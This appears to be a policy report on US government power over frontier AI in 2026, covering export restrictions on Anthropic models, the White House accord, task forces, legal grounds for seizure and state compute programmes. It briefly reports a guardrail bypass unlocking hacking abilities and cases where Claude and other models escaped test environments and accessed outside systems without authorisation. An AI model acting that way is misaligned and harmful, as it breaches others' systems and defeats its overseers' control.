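The letter did not bar American citizens from using the models, but Anthropic disabled both for everyone, saying it could not block only foreigners at short notice. This is difficult because a corporate account can have both American and foreign users. Legion LegalTech, for example, used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. The company sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its legal authority.

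### What caused the shutdown?

Commerce gave two legal grounds for the letter. One was its power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was an unacceptable risk that the models would reach military intelligence users in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

According to Mondaq's summary of public reporting, the more specific trigger appears to have been a US company telling senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safety guardrails. This method could give users access to the models' full hacking abilities, such as finding flaws in software that are unknown to its makers and writing working code to exploit them.

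These accounts are compatible, because Commerce explained why foreigners should not have the models and Anthropic explained why Americans lost them too. It is still unclear how closely the restriction fitted the problem. A rule based on nationality makes sense if the main worry is foreign spies, but an American criminal could have used the same method to bypass the guardrails. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for using those grounds to restrict every foreigner in every country.

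The shutdown was also broad because Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly. If it could have, the same letter might have left most American customers unaffected. A government that acts in a hurry may impose far more restrictions than it ordered, because it does not know what the developer's systems can do.

### How the models came back

On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick sent a second one. It exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It did not deal with exemptions for Fable 5. Anthropic announced that the government had approved Mythos 5 for use by a set of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

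The original letter's licence requirement applied only to foreigners, but by late June Anthropic was describing government approval for a chosen group of American organisations. For a few days, the government was in effect helping to choose a frontier model's customers, which is close to requiring permission before release.

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). That was 18 days after the first letter, although approved users of Mythos 5 had a way to regain access after 14 days.

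On 26 June, the day of the second letter, another developer announced that it had shown its next generation of models to the government before launch. At the government's request, it was releasing them first to a small group of trusted partners, whose identities it had shared with the government. It called this a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a "repeatable process" for future releases.

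No published order compelled this developer to limit its release, and it may have thought doing so was wise anyway. But it agreed while Anthropic's models were still under restriction. The government had just shown that it could cut off a company's most capable models, which gave the next company a strong reason to agree to a request. Although early access under the order of 2 June is voluntary, it gives officials time to ask for changes to a release, and the events of June gave companies a reason to accept them.

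### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The signing came four days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic and one day before the Pentagon's deadline for ending its activities involving the company.

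Under the two-page accord, each company should build four layers of checks. Internal controls should monitor a model's abilities and alignment (how far it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers and keep models from breaking into computer systems. An internal team should check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems. An outside auditor or evaluator should make its own assessment, and an independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company acts on them.

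Recent incidents prompted the clause about models breaking into systems. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

Under these four layers, the auditors report to the company's own board. The text gives no government agency the power to see the reports, delay a training run or block a release. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes a passage suggesting that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Until then, the accord gives the state less formal power than Biden's reporting rules did, because companies can break their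 promises without violating any new law.

Even so, the accord may improve safety. An outside auditor can find problems that a company's staff missed or ignored, and a written warning makes it harder for a board committee to claim later that it didn't know. Much depends on whether the auditor can speak freely and the board is willing to delay a profitable model.

### The new name for AI

The same day, Trump signed an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official government language, as the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The term is confusing because the order applies it to AI in general, not only to superintelligence in Aschenbrenner's sense.

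For now, the existing legal definition of AI also serves as the definition of super intelligence, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*. The order gave the president's science and technology assistant 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new definition to Congress, along with matching changes to existing laws. The order gives the government no new power over developers, but a legal definition could matter more, because any future law would need one to determine which systems and companies it covers.

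Trump's rhetoric was much stronger than that of either document. At the White House event, he said the competition with China would have a winner and a loser, and probably no second place. That comes close to Aschenbrenner's view of the stakes, but he thought they called for a government project, while Trump asked the companies to supervise themselves.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In early October Trump announced a body to coordinate the government's work on AI, the Super Intelligence Force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, whom Trump had also made his "AI czar". The Hindustan Times names three vice-chairs:

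- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering
- Scott Kupor, head of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce

Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth are also members. David Sacks, a former AI czar, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside the government. The force reports to Trump and to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

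Security officials have a large role in the force. The country's intelligence chief chairs it, and the defence secretary who excluded Anthropic is a member. The Commerce Department wrote the June letters, but its secretary, Lutnick, is not among the members named in these reports. Over time, the force could bring decisions about frontier AI closer to the president and the security agencies.

The White House's AI task force has a mandate mostly to study and coordinate. It is to examine the risks AI poses to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services and the water supply, as well as biological threats. It has 120 days to send Trump a report on these risks and on cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter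 at its first meeting on 15 October. Counted from that day, the 120 days end on 12 February 2027.

CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* describes how the members divided the work. Michael leads a committee on reporting and response, Kupor leads one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson leads one on law enforcement and responsibility. Sacks leads a study of risks. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, lead a separate group that oversees how companies carry out the September accord. Clayton said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, so the task force is not an enforcement agency.

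The clearest signs of stronger control may come from Michael's committee, which is to develop ways for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and "jailbreaks" (methods of getting around a model's safeguards). According to the Hindustan Times, the charter also proposes examining whether the law should require such warnings. Such a law would bring back compulsory federal reporting, which Trump ended in 2025, but companies would report security incidents rather than planned training runs. It might also have helped in June, when officials reportedly learned of the weakness in Anthropic's models from another company.

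The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to the White House account cited in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Clayton expects the rules for AI to develop through dialogue, and has pointed to how the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission handle risk management. The comparison is odd, because banks know the Federal Reserve can punish them if the dialogue fails. Democrats in Congress made a related criticism. Representative Lori Trahan said the initiative lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would lead to real protections or only good publicity.

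The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that it coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI and serves as the department's contact with Trump's force. The stated targets of the department's task force are foreign states, international criminal organisations, and individuals or companies that commit fraud or other crimes.

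The task force can ask federal prosecutors to notify it when they seek to open an AI investigation, and again before they seek charges or settle a case. This could prevent offices from working against each other. It would also give the department's political leaders early notice of any case against an AI company, and perhaps a chance to influence it. That gives the government leverage over developers, although it has little to do with running their laboratories.

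### Deadlines for the accord

The administration has begun to turn the accord's general promises into tasks with deadlines. On 3 December members of the force met representatives of the six companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the deadlines from a White House statement. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for introducing internal controls. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have held a board committee meeting to review their compliance.

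These dates make the accord easier to enforce through publicity, since reporters and legislators can ask in January whether each company has an auditor. But the dates do not create a penalty for missing a deadline. The government now seems to be lightly supervising a promise, which is more than the companies agreed to in September but less than required reporting.

### Who decides on a release?

A US developer still normally decides when to release a model. The events of June showed that the government can overrule that decision almost at once with a letter to one company, without a new law, and that it can also influence a release by asking. So far the government's power has worked mainly as a veto. Commerce could stop foreigners from using Fable 5, and the Pentagon could stop its own contractors from using Claude, but the Pentagon could not make Anthropic accept its terms. None of these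 measures ordered a company to train or release a model, or to remove a model's refusals.

The United States had not taken over frontier AI by early December 2026, if a takeover means that the government can routinely overrule a company on training, release and use. It had come closest on release. The "repeatable process" that the second developer mentioned could make government intervention in releases routine. If companies always show new models to officials first and accept their requests about timing and customers, the United States will have something close to a licensing system, even though the order of 2 June rejected one.

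These cases are weak evidence about whether the government will buy or seize an AI company. Neither Commerce nor the Pentagon took any shares, model weights or data centres, and the debate over public stakes in AI companies has mostly been about who should profit from those companies. The government also did not need ownership for its action in June, which left customers unable to use Fable 5 for 18 days while Anthropic still owned it.

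## Does US law allow a full takeover?

No current US law lets a president take ownership of an AI company on the grounds that its models have become important to the country. Several laws do let a president put the government first in line for a company's products, block a model's export and, in narrow circumstances, occupy a factory. Going further would probably require a new act of Congress, like those passed for the railways in 1918 and atomic energy in 1946.

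### The Defense Production Act

*A DPA for the 21st Century*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, observes that talk of the Defense Production Act during the pandemic strengthened a belief that the act is a way to nationalise industry. That belief was once closer to the truth. Title II of the original act let the president requisition materials, property and facilities for national defence, but that power ended in 1953, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Production Act*. Congress has renewed the act at least 53 times, by the count of the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, but has never restored Title II.

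The strongest remaining powers are in Title I, which is in the U.S. Code under *Priority in contracts and orders*. The president can require a company to accept a defence contract and perform it ahead of its other work. He can also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence. The power over contracts does not cover employment contracts, so he could not use it to make a researcher join a government project.

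Priority orders are routine in defence procurement, including for software. Applied to AI, they would get the government the same service as other customers, only sooner. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that allocation is broader and barely tested. The government used it to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War, but has rarely used it since, except during the pandemic.

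Allocation could matter most for compute, because a president might use it to assign data-centre capacity to a state programme. But before controlling a material's general distribution in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that meeting defence needs any other way would seriously disrupt civilian supply. Trump made such a finding for ventilators and protective equipment in March 2020.

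The law is less clear on whether the government can demand something a company does not sell. In the February dispute, the Pentagon could have asked for Claude without Anthropic's contractual restrictions. The government would argue that this is the same product on different terms, and Anthropic would argue that it offers no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the government has the slightly stronger argument because the allocation power is broad.

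An order to retrain Claude without its refusals would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Federal regulations let a company reject a priority order for an item it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Under the "major questions" doctrine, courts also require an agency to have clear authority from Congress before it claims a vast new power. In the government's favour, the Defense Production Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology.

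Title VII lets the government demand information. Biden's order used it to make developers report who owned and possessed their model weights, as LawAI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* describes, but those reports did not give the government the weights themselves.

These powers are also temporary. On 2 September 2026, the president signed a stopgap law that moved the act's expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Authorizing Extensions*, 2026; White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026). If Congress lets the act lapse, as it did for some weeks in late 2025, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts. They can arguably still place orders under open-ended contracts that already have priority, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*.

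A House committee voted 41–0 in April 2026 for a bill that would renew the Defense Production Act until 2031 but limit the use of Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) says this could narrow presidential discretion. The limit would be modest, since a president can declare a national emergency himself, but he would have to do so publicly before threatening a company as Hegseth did.

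### Powers to seize a factory

Two other laws do mention seizure. Under the Selective Service Act, the president can order goods for the armed forces from any company able to make them, and can seize the company's plant if it refuses (U.S. Code, *Utilization of industry*). The act is harshest on steelmakers, whose executives can go to prison for up to three years for refusing, according to FindLaw's *Utilization of industry*.

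Orders above $25 million are slow because the president must notify the armed services committees and wait 60 days while Congress is in session, according to PolicyRisk's *Utilization of Industry*. He must also consult the National Security Resources Board, which the government abolished in 1953.

The other law, found in the U.S. Code under *Industrial mobilization*, applies only in wartime or "when war is imminent". It lets the president order from a company anything it makes or could make, and seize the plant if the company does not comply. Competition with China over AI would hardly meet that condition by itself, though a military crisis over Taiwan might.

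Both laws are better suited to data centres than to models. They also give the government only temporary possession of a plant, not ownership of it.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets a president who has declared an emergency over a threat wholly or largely from abroad block or regulate transactions in property in which a foreigner has an interest. Presidents mostly use the law for sanctions. A government lawyer might try to apply it to an AI company with foreign investors or customers, but freezing the company's property would not transfer ownership to the government. IEEPA allows confiscation only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only from the foreigners responsible.

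Courts have also become stricter about the use of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). In early 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the core of the tariffs that Trump imposed under it. In 2020, federal judges blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok, partly because the law exempts "informational materials". An AI company could argue that this exemption also covers a chatbot's answers.

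### Export controls on a model and on access to it

Export control law is the one law the government has used to cut off access to a frontier model, through its June 2026 letters to Anthropic. According to an analysis in Mondaq, the first letter was unprecedented in two ways.

The letter treated the model itself as controlled technology, but export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify that item. An earlier rule from January 2025, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, had covered only model weights.

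Counting remote access as an export was also new. Commerce had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and those opinions are still on its website. Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give Commerce this power, and a challenger can argue that the bill would be unnecessary if Commerce already had it.

These are good arguments, but a court might not reach them quickly. The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce from most of the usual rules for court review of agency decisions, so a challenger has to show that Commerce exceeded its authority or violated the Constitution. More important for a takeover, export law can only stop a transfer, not make a company give its model to the government or build a different one.

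### Secrecy orders

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order an inventor to keep an invention secret if publishing it in a patent would harm national security. Several thousand such orders are in force. They apply to inventions in patent applications, so they don't cover training methods that a company keeps as trade secrets. An inventor under an order can claim compensation.

Ordinary classification covers only information that the government owns, controls or pays for. It would apply to a model trained under a secret defence contract but not to one that a company trained with its own money. To classify private AI research, the government would need the company's agreement or a new law.

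### The steel seizure case

A president might claim that the Constitution allows him to act without a statute. President Truman tried this on 8 April 1952, when a steel strike threatened arms production for the Korean War. He ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

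Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that the seizure order rested on neither. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants to settle strikes and had rejected the idea. Two statutes, the Selective Service Act and the old Title II, did allow seizures, but the government admitted it had not met their conditions.

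Judges today rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which sorts presidential actions into three categories. The president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action. When Congress has been silent, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend more on events than on legal theory. His power is at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress, because he can then rely only on his own constitutional powers.

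A priority order for an existing model belongs in Jackson's first category. Seizing an AI company by proclamation would probably belong in the last, since Congress ended the general power to requisition property and attached conditions to the seizure powers it kept. The government would reply that letting a power expire is not the same as forbidding its use, and that Congress has never addressed frontier AI. It could cite *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Supreme Court let the president suspend claims against Iran, partly because Congress had long accepted presidents settling claims against foreign governments.

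*Youngstown* offers little protection against a deal that the company accepts. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* points out that Truman seized the steel mills against their owners' wishes, while the Trump administration has bought its stakes with the companies' consent. A company that agrees under pressure also gives up its best grounds for suing.

### The duty to pay

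The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation, usually the property's market value, when it takes private property for public use. This does not prevent a takeover, but it could make one extremely expensive.

Model weights are probably property that the government must pay for if it takes them. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects trade secrets, whose value depends on keeping others from having them. So the government might owe money even if it took only a copy of the weights. It can owe money for temporary control too. After the government seized a coal mine in 1943 to prevent a strike, it had to cover losses caused by a wage increase it had imposed.

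Stopping a business can cost the government much less than running it. During the Second World War, the government closed gold mines to free workers and equipment for more useful mining, and in 1958 the Supreme Court held that it owed the owners nothing. A ban on releasing a model, or a pause in training, would be closer to that order than to a seizure. The government therefore has a financial reason to prefer the kind of veto it used in June.

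The Cairo Review adds that a direct takeover would raise difficult questions about liability, intellectual property and competition law. A dispute over compensation alone could last for years, but it would not necessarily delay the takeover, because the owner normally has to give up lawfully taken property and sue for payment afterwards.

### Free speech

A company might also argue that the First Amendment protects training a model as expression, which Rozenshtein considers unsettled. If choices about training are like an editor's choices, forcing Anthropic to remove Claude's refusals would make the company express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that the First Amendment protects some decisions by social media companies about what to show users, but several justices doubted how far that principle goes.

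An older comparison is the 1990s dispute over encryption software. The US government restricted its export, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish his code. An appeals panel agreed with him in 1999 that the licensing rules violated free speech, but the court withdrew the opinion for a rehearing and the government then loosened the rules. A free speech claim about model weights would be weaker, because nobody can read weights to understand ideas the way programmers read source code. It would be weaker still if the government wanted an unaltered copy of the weights for its own use.

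### The railways, 1917 to 1920

President Woodrow Wilson took control of the railways on 28 December 1917, after wartime traffic had left loaded freight cars stuck on the lines to the eastern ports. He used a clause in a 1916 army funding act that let the president take over transport systems in wartime. He put the railways under his treasury secretary, William McAdoo, who ran competing lines as one system, shared their cars and terminals, and raised wages and rates.

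Congress settled the terms about three months later, in the Federal Control Act of March 1918. The owners kept their property and received an annual payment based on their average operating income over the three years to June 1917. The act required the government to return the railways within 21 months of a peace treaty. When North Dakota tried to enforce its own lower rates, the Supreme Court ruled in 1919 that federal control prevailed. Unions campaigned for permanent public ownership, but Congress returned the railways to their owners on 1 March 1920. Federal control had cost the Treasury more than $1 billion.

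In the railway case, a president acted quickly on a short clause, and Congress worked out the details once he was in control. A takeover of AI companies could follow the same sequence, but Congress would first have to pass a new clause, because the one still in force covers only transport. The railway payment formula would suit AI companies badly. It was based on past earnings, which were steady for railways, but investors value AI companies mainly for profits they hope to see later. The formula would pay those investors very little, and they would challenge it in court.

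### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. It made a five-member civilian commission the owner of all fissionable material in the country (uranium and plutonium suitable for bombs or reactors) and of nearly all the plants that could produce it. Private companies could work for the commission as contractors. The act also abolished patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons or for making fissionable material, and compensated anyone who already held one.

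The rules on knowledge were even stricter. "Restricted data" covered the design of weapons, the production of fissionable material and its use for power. Information in these categories was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even a scientist with no connection to the government. Anyone who revealed it intending to harm the United States could face the death penalty. A later version of the secrecy rule remains in force, and in 1979 the government used it to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information.

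In 1954 Congress let companies own reactors under licence and opened much of the research to them. The government kept ownership of the nuclear fuel until 1964.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 shows that Congress can create a state monopoly over a whole technology, but conditions at the time were unusually favourable. The government had paid for the bomb project and already owned its plants, so there were few private owners to compensate. Frontier AI began with private money, and much of the knowledge behind it is in published papers. A similar law for AI would probably work better on advanced chips, which are the nearest equivalent to uranium, than on ideas that researchers around the world already know.

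### "Potential nationalization" in the Senate

On 29 September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025). The bill would create a testing programme at the Energy Department covering any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The programme would also propose options, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seems likely to arise.

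Senator Marsha Blackburn included similar wording in a draft bill of nearly 300 pages in March 2026. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) criticises the draft partly because it directs the Energy Department to study nationalisation. The Cairo Review interprets the wording as contingency planning. This is more accurate than calling either text a nationalisation bill, because both would only have officials study the option, and Congress would have to pass another law to carry it out.

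Another clause in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have a more immediate effect by requiring developers to give the Energy Department their code, training data and model weights on request, if the programme needed them. A company that refused could not release its model and would pay a fine of at least $1 million a day. The ban would hurt a large developer much more than the fine.

The clause might also let the government avoid the duty to pay. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court found no taking where a pesticide maker had submitted data knowing that the government might use it, because the company received permission to sell its product in return. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the court refused to extend this reasoning to raisin growers who had to give up part of their crop, because selling raisins was not a special privilege that the government could grant in exchange.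 The courts would have to decide whether selling a frontier model is more like selling a dangerous pesticide or selling raisins, and the developers' own warnings about their models would help the government argue that it is like selling a pesticide.

### An order to hand over the weights

Suppose Title I is in force and a president orders a company to deliver the weights of its newest model to the Pentagon within three days. He would most likely cite the allocation power and the power to make companies accept contracts. The act's definition of "materials" includes products and some technical information, so he could argue that weights qualify. The Selective Service Act would be a poor alternative because an order this valuable would trigger the 60-day wait.

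The company could argue that it sells access to its model and has never sold the weights, so the order would require a product it does not supply. It could also argue that permanently acquiring a company's main asset is requisition, which Congress stopped authorising in 1953, and that such a large power needs clearer words than "allocate". These arguments seem at least as good as the government's, though no court has ruled on them. The company would also have a strong claim for compensation, but this would probably not stop the transfer.

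Wilfully refusing an order under the act is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. Rozenshtein therefore expects a company that receives one to comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which judges can sometimes grant within days. That approach suits a dispute over contract terms better than one over model weights, because the government could copy the weights as soon as it received them. A company ordered to hand over weights would do better to go to court before the deadline.

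A judge would consider how likely the company was to win, whether waiting would cause it irreparable harm, and what the public interest required. The company's best argument would be that once a file has been copied, nobody can reliably undo it. The government would argue that delay endangered national security, and judges often defer to such claims. As a compromise, the court could hold an encrypted copy while the case continued. The steel case took 55 days from seizure to final ruling, and the courts could probably move that fast again.

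But the government might be able to bypass the developer by sending the order to the cloud company whose data centres store the weights. Under the Defense Production Act, no one has to pay damages for complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid, so the cloud company would have little legal reason to refuse. If the order were secret, the developer might not learn of it in time to ask a judge to intervene.

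## Could a state programme match the companies in money, chips and staff?

If a court let the government take a company's model weights, the government would get only the company's existing models. To stay at the frontier, it would have to build the next model. It could set up a rival programme with its own chips and researchers, or take over the companies' data centres and teams and carry on their work.

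The closest thing to a rival programme in the United States is the Genesis Mission, and it is not very close.

### What the Genesis Mission does

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The order required the Energy Department to combine the national laboratories, their supercomputers and federal scientific data into one research system, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). More than 15 agencies had joined by July 2026. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists projects that include finding the causes of chronic disease, training models on rare childhood cancers, predicting the electricity grid's behaviour, and speeding up the design and certification of nuclear weapon parts.

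Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who runs the mission, wants it to double the productivity of American research and development within a decade, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. The department received more than 5,000 proposals and started 297 projects in the first year.

None of the listed challenges is to build a frontier model. Some of the projects train models, but for narrow purposes such as predicting when roads and bridges need repair. "Super Intelligence" in the title of the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) is the administration's new name for AI in general, so it does not indicate how capable the systems are.

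The mission also relies on the companies that a rival state programme would have to compete with. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia are among the contributors of $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). That is nearly half the size of the government's contribution.

### The spending gap

Federal agencies have committed a little over $5 billion to the mission, but much of this may not be new money. Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that it would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, and that total federal research funding was due to fall in 2027.

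Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to invest $720 billion to $740 billion of capital in 2026, according to the October tally in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). In January they had expected about $640 billion. The October figure is about $145 for every dollar of the $5 billion in federal money for the Genesis Mission.

The true ratio could be higher, because the White House gave no period for the $5 billion and agencies may spend it over several years. It could also be lower, because the companies' total includes spending that has little to do with AI. For example, only $51 billion of the $79 billion that Amazon invested in the third quarter went to its cloud business. Still, most of the four companies' spending goes to AI, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*.

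A state programme would only have to match one leading developer, not the whole industry. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. That one year of spending is about ten times the federal commitment to Genesis. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year, three times the Genesis commitment, to rent one of xAI's data centres and part of another.

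Congress has shown little interest in closing the gap. Both chambers rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis-related work, and Gil says a lack of funding is limiting the mission.

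### What a new Manhattan Project would cost

The United States has spent far more than this on a single technology before. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), an analysis for Epoch AI, converts the cost of the Manhattan Project to 2025 terms using its share of national income. At its peak, the project took about 0.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP). The paper's figures imply a 2025 GDP of about $30.5 trillion, and 0.4% of that is $122 billion a year. The Apollo programme peaked at about 0.8%, equivalent to $244 billion a year.

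The whole Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or very roughly $35 billion in today's prices. This is much smaller than the figure based on share of national income, which is a better measure of the country's effort because the economy is now many times larger.

| Spending | Amount | Multiple of federal Genesis money |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission, federal commitments | $5 billion (no stated period) | 1 |
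| OpenAI, compute in 2026 | $50 billion | 10 |
| Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, per year | $122 billion | 24 |
| Apollo's peak share of GDP, per year | $244 billion | 49 |
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, capital spending in 2026 | $720–740 billion | 144–148 |

Each of the four companies in the last row is investing more this year than the $122 billion that the Manhattan Project's peak would cost today. That sum would still buy a serious programme. Berg and Ho assume that 80% of the money goes on hardware, and their chip prices imply roughly $45,000 for the computing power of one H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. On those assumptions, one year's budget would buy about 2.2 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, but its computing power was growing about fourfold a year.

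The government could therefore afford to build a competitor to OpenAI, though it would start about a year behind in chips. The obstacle is political, since the annual cost would be about a hundred times the $1.2 billion that both chambers refused. The programme would need chips from the same suppliers as the companies. Priority orders could get the government its chips first, but only by delaying the companies' orders.

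### How large a model could a national project train?

Berg and Ho estimated that a national project could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ computing operations by the end of 2027. The run would be about 500 times as large as the biggest known run in mid-2025 and 10,000 times as large as the one that produced GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. They said they were not predicting or recommending such a project.

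They reached the figure in two ways. One starts with Apollo's share of GDP, $244 billion a year, spent for three years. Chips get about 30% more powerful per dollar each year, so the three years together buy 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 = 3.99 times as much computing power as the first year's budget would at 2025 prices. The project then uses all its chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40% of their maximum speed. Using less precise numbers in the calculations doubles that speed. The result is

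0.8 × ($244 × 10⁹) × 3.99 × (2.2 × 10¹⁰) × (8.64 × 10⁶) × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹,

where 2.2 × 10¹⁰ is the number of operations per second that a dollar of hardware bought in 2025.

The other method starts from a forecast of Nvidia's sales and assumes that the project gathers most of the AI chips in the United States, about 27 million H100-equivalents. Berg and Ho calculate that these could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days.

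Berg and Ho think electricity would not stop the project. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but developers already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired power in 2027. Berg and Ho also suggest that the government could requisition nearby power plants under the Defense Production Act. The act no longer allows that, though the government could still give its turbine orders priority.

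The estimate assumes plenty of money and political support, and a steady supply of chips. A war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, could cut off that supply just when a government most wanted the project. Berg and Ho also warn that developers need time for smaller test runs before they can safely scale up a method, and more chips do not remove that delay.

Their second method also depends on consolidating the companies' chips, so it is of little use for judging what a separate state programme could do. They think consolidation alone would bring larger training runs forward by about a year, because it would give the biggest project four or five times as much compute.

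Private growth has since overtaken some of these assumptions. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year, or about 3% of US GDP, nearly four times the share spent on Apollo. The world's stock of AI chips tripled in a year to about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If it triples again in 2026, it will reach 60 million, more than twice what Berg and Ho expected an American project to have by the end of 2027. OpenAI alone forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2027, more than the 7.4 gigawatts the national project would need.

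A company may still not complete a training run of that size by then, because companies divide their chips between training, experiments and serving customers, and compete with one another for new ones. A government could still help by concentrating the chips on a single run, but it would have to take them over from the companies.

### Whose data centres would it take?

A government that took over OpenAI or Anthropic would not acquire most of the chips the company uses, because both companies rent most of their compute. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

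The companies use much of their computing capacity for other work. Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Google says that about half of its computing for machine learning goes to its cloud business, and Meta uses many of its chips to choose posts and advertisements. A state project could take these chips, but the banks, hospitals and retailers that rent them would complain to Congress.

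The equipment would keep working under a new owner, at least for a while, but it would quickly fall behind if the new owner stopped buying more. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that rate, a data centre that held the record when it was seized would have an eighth of the new record-holder's computing power 21 months later.

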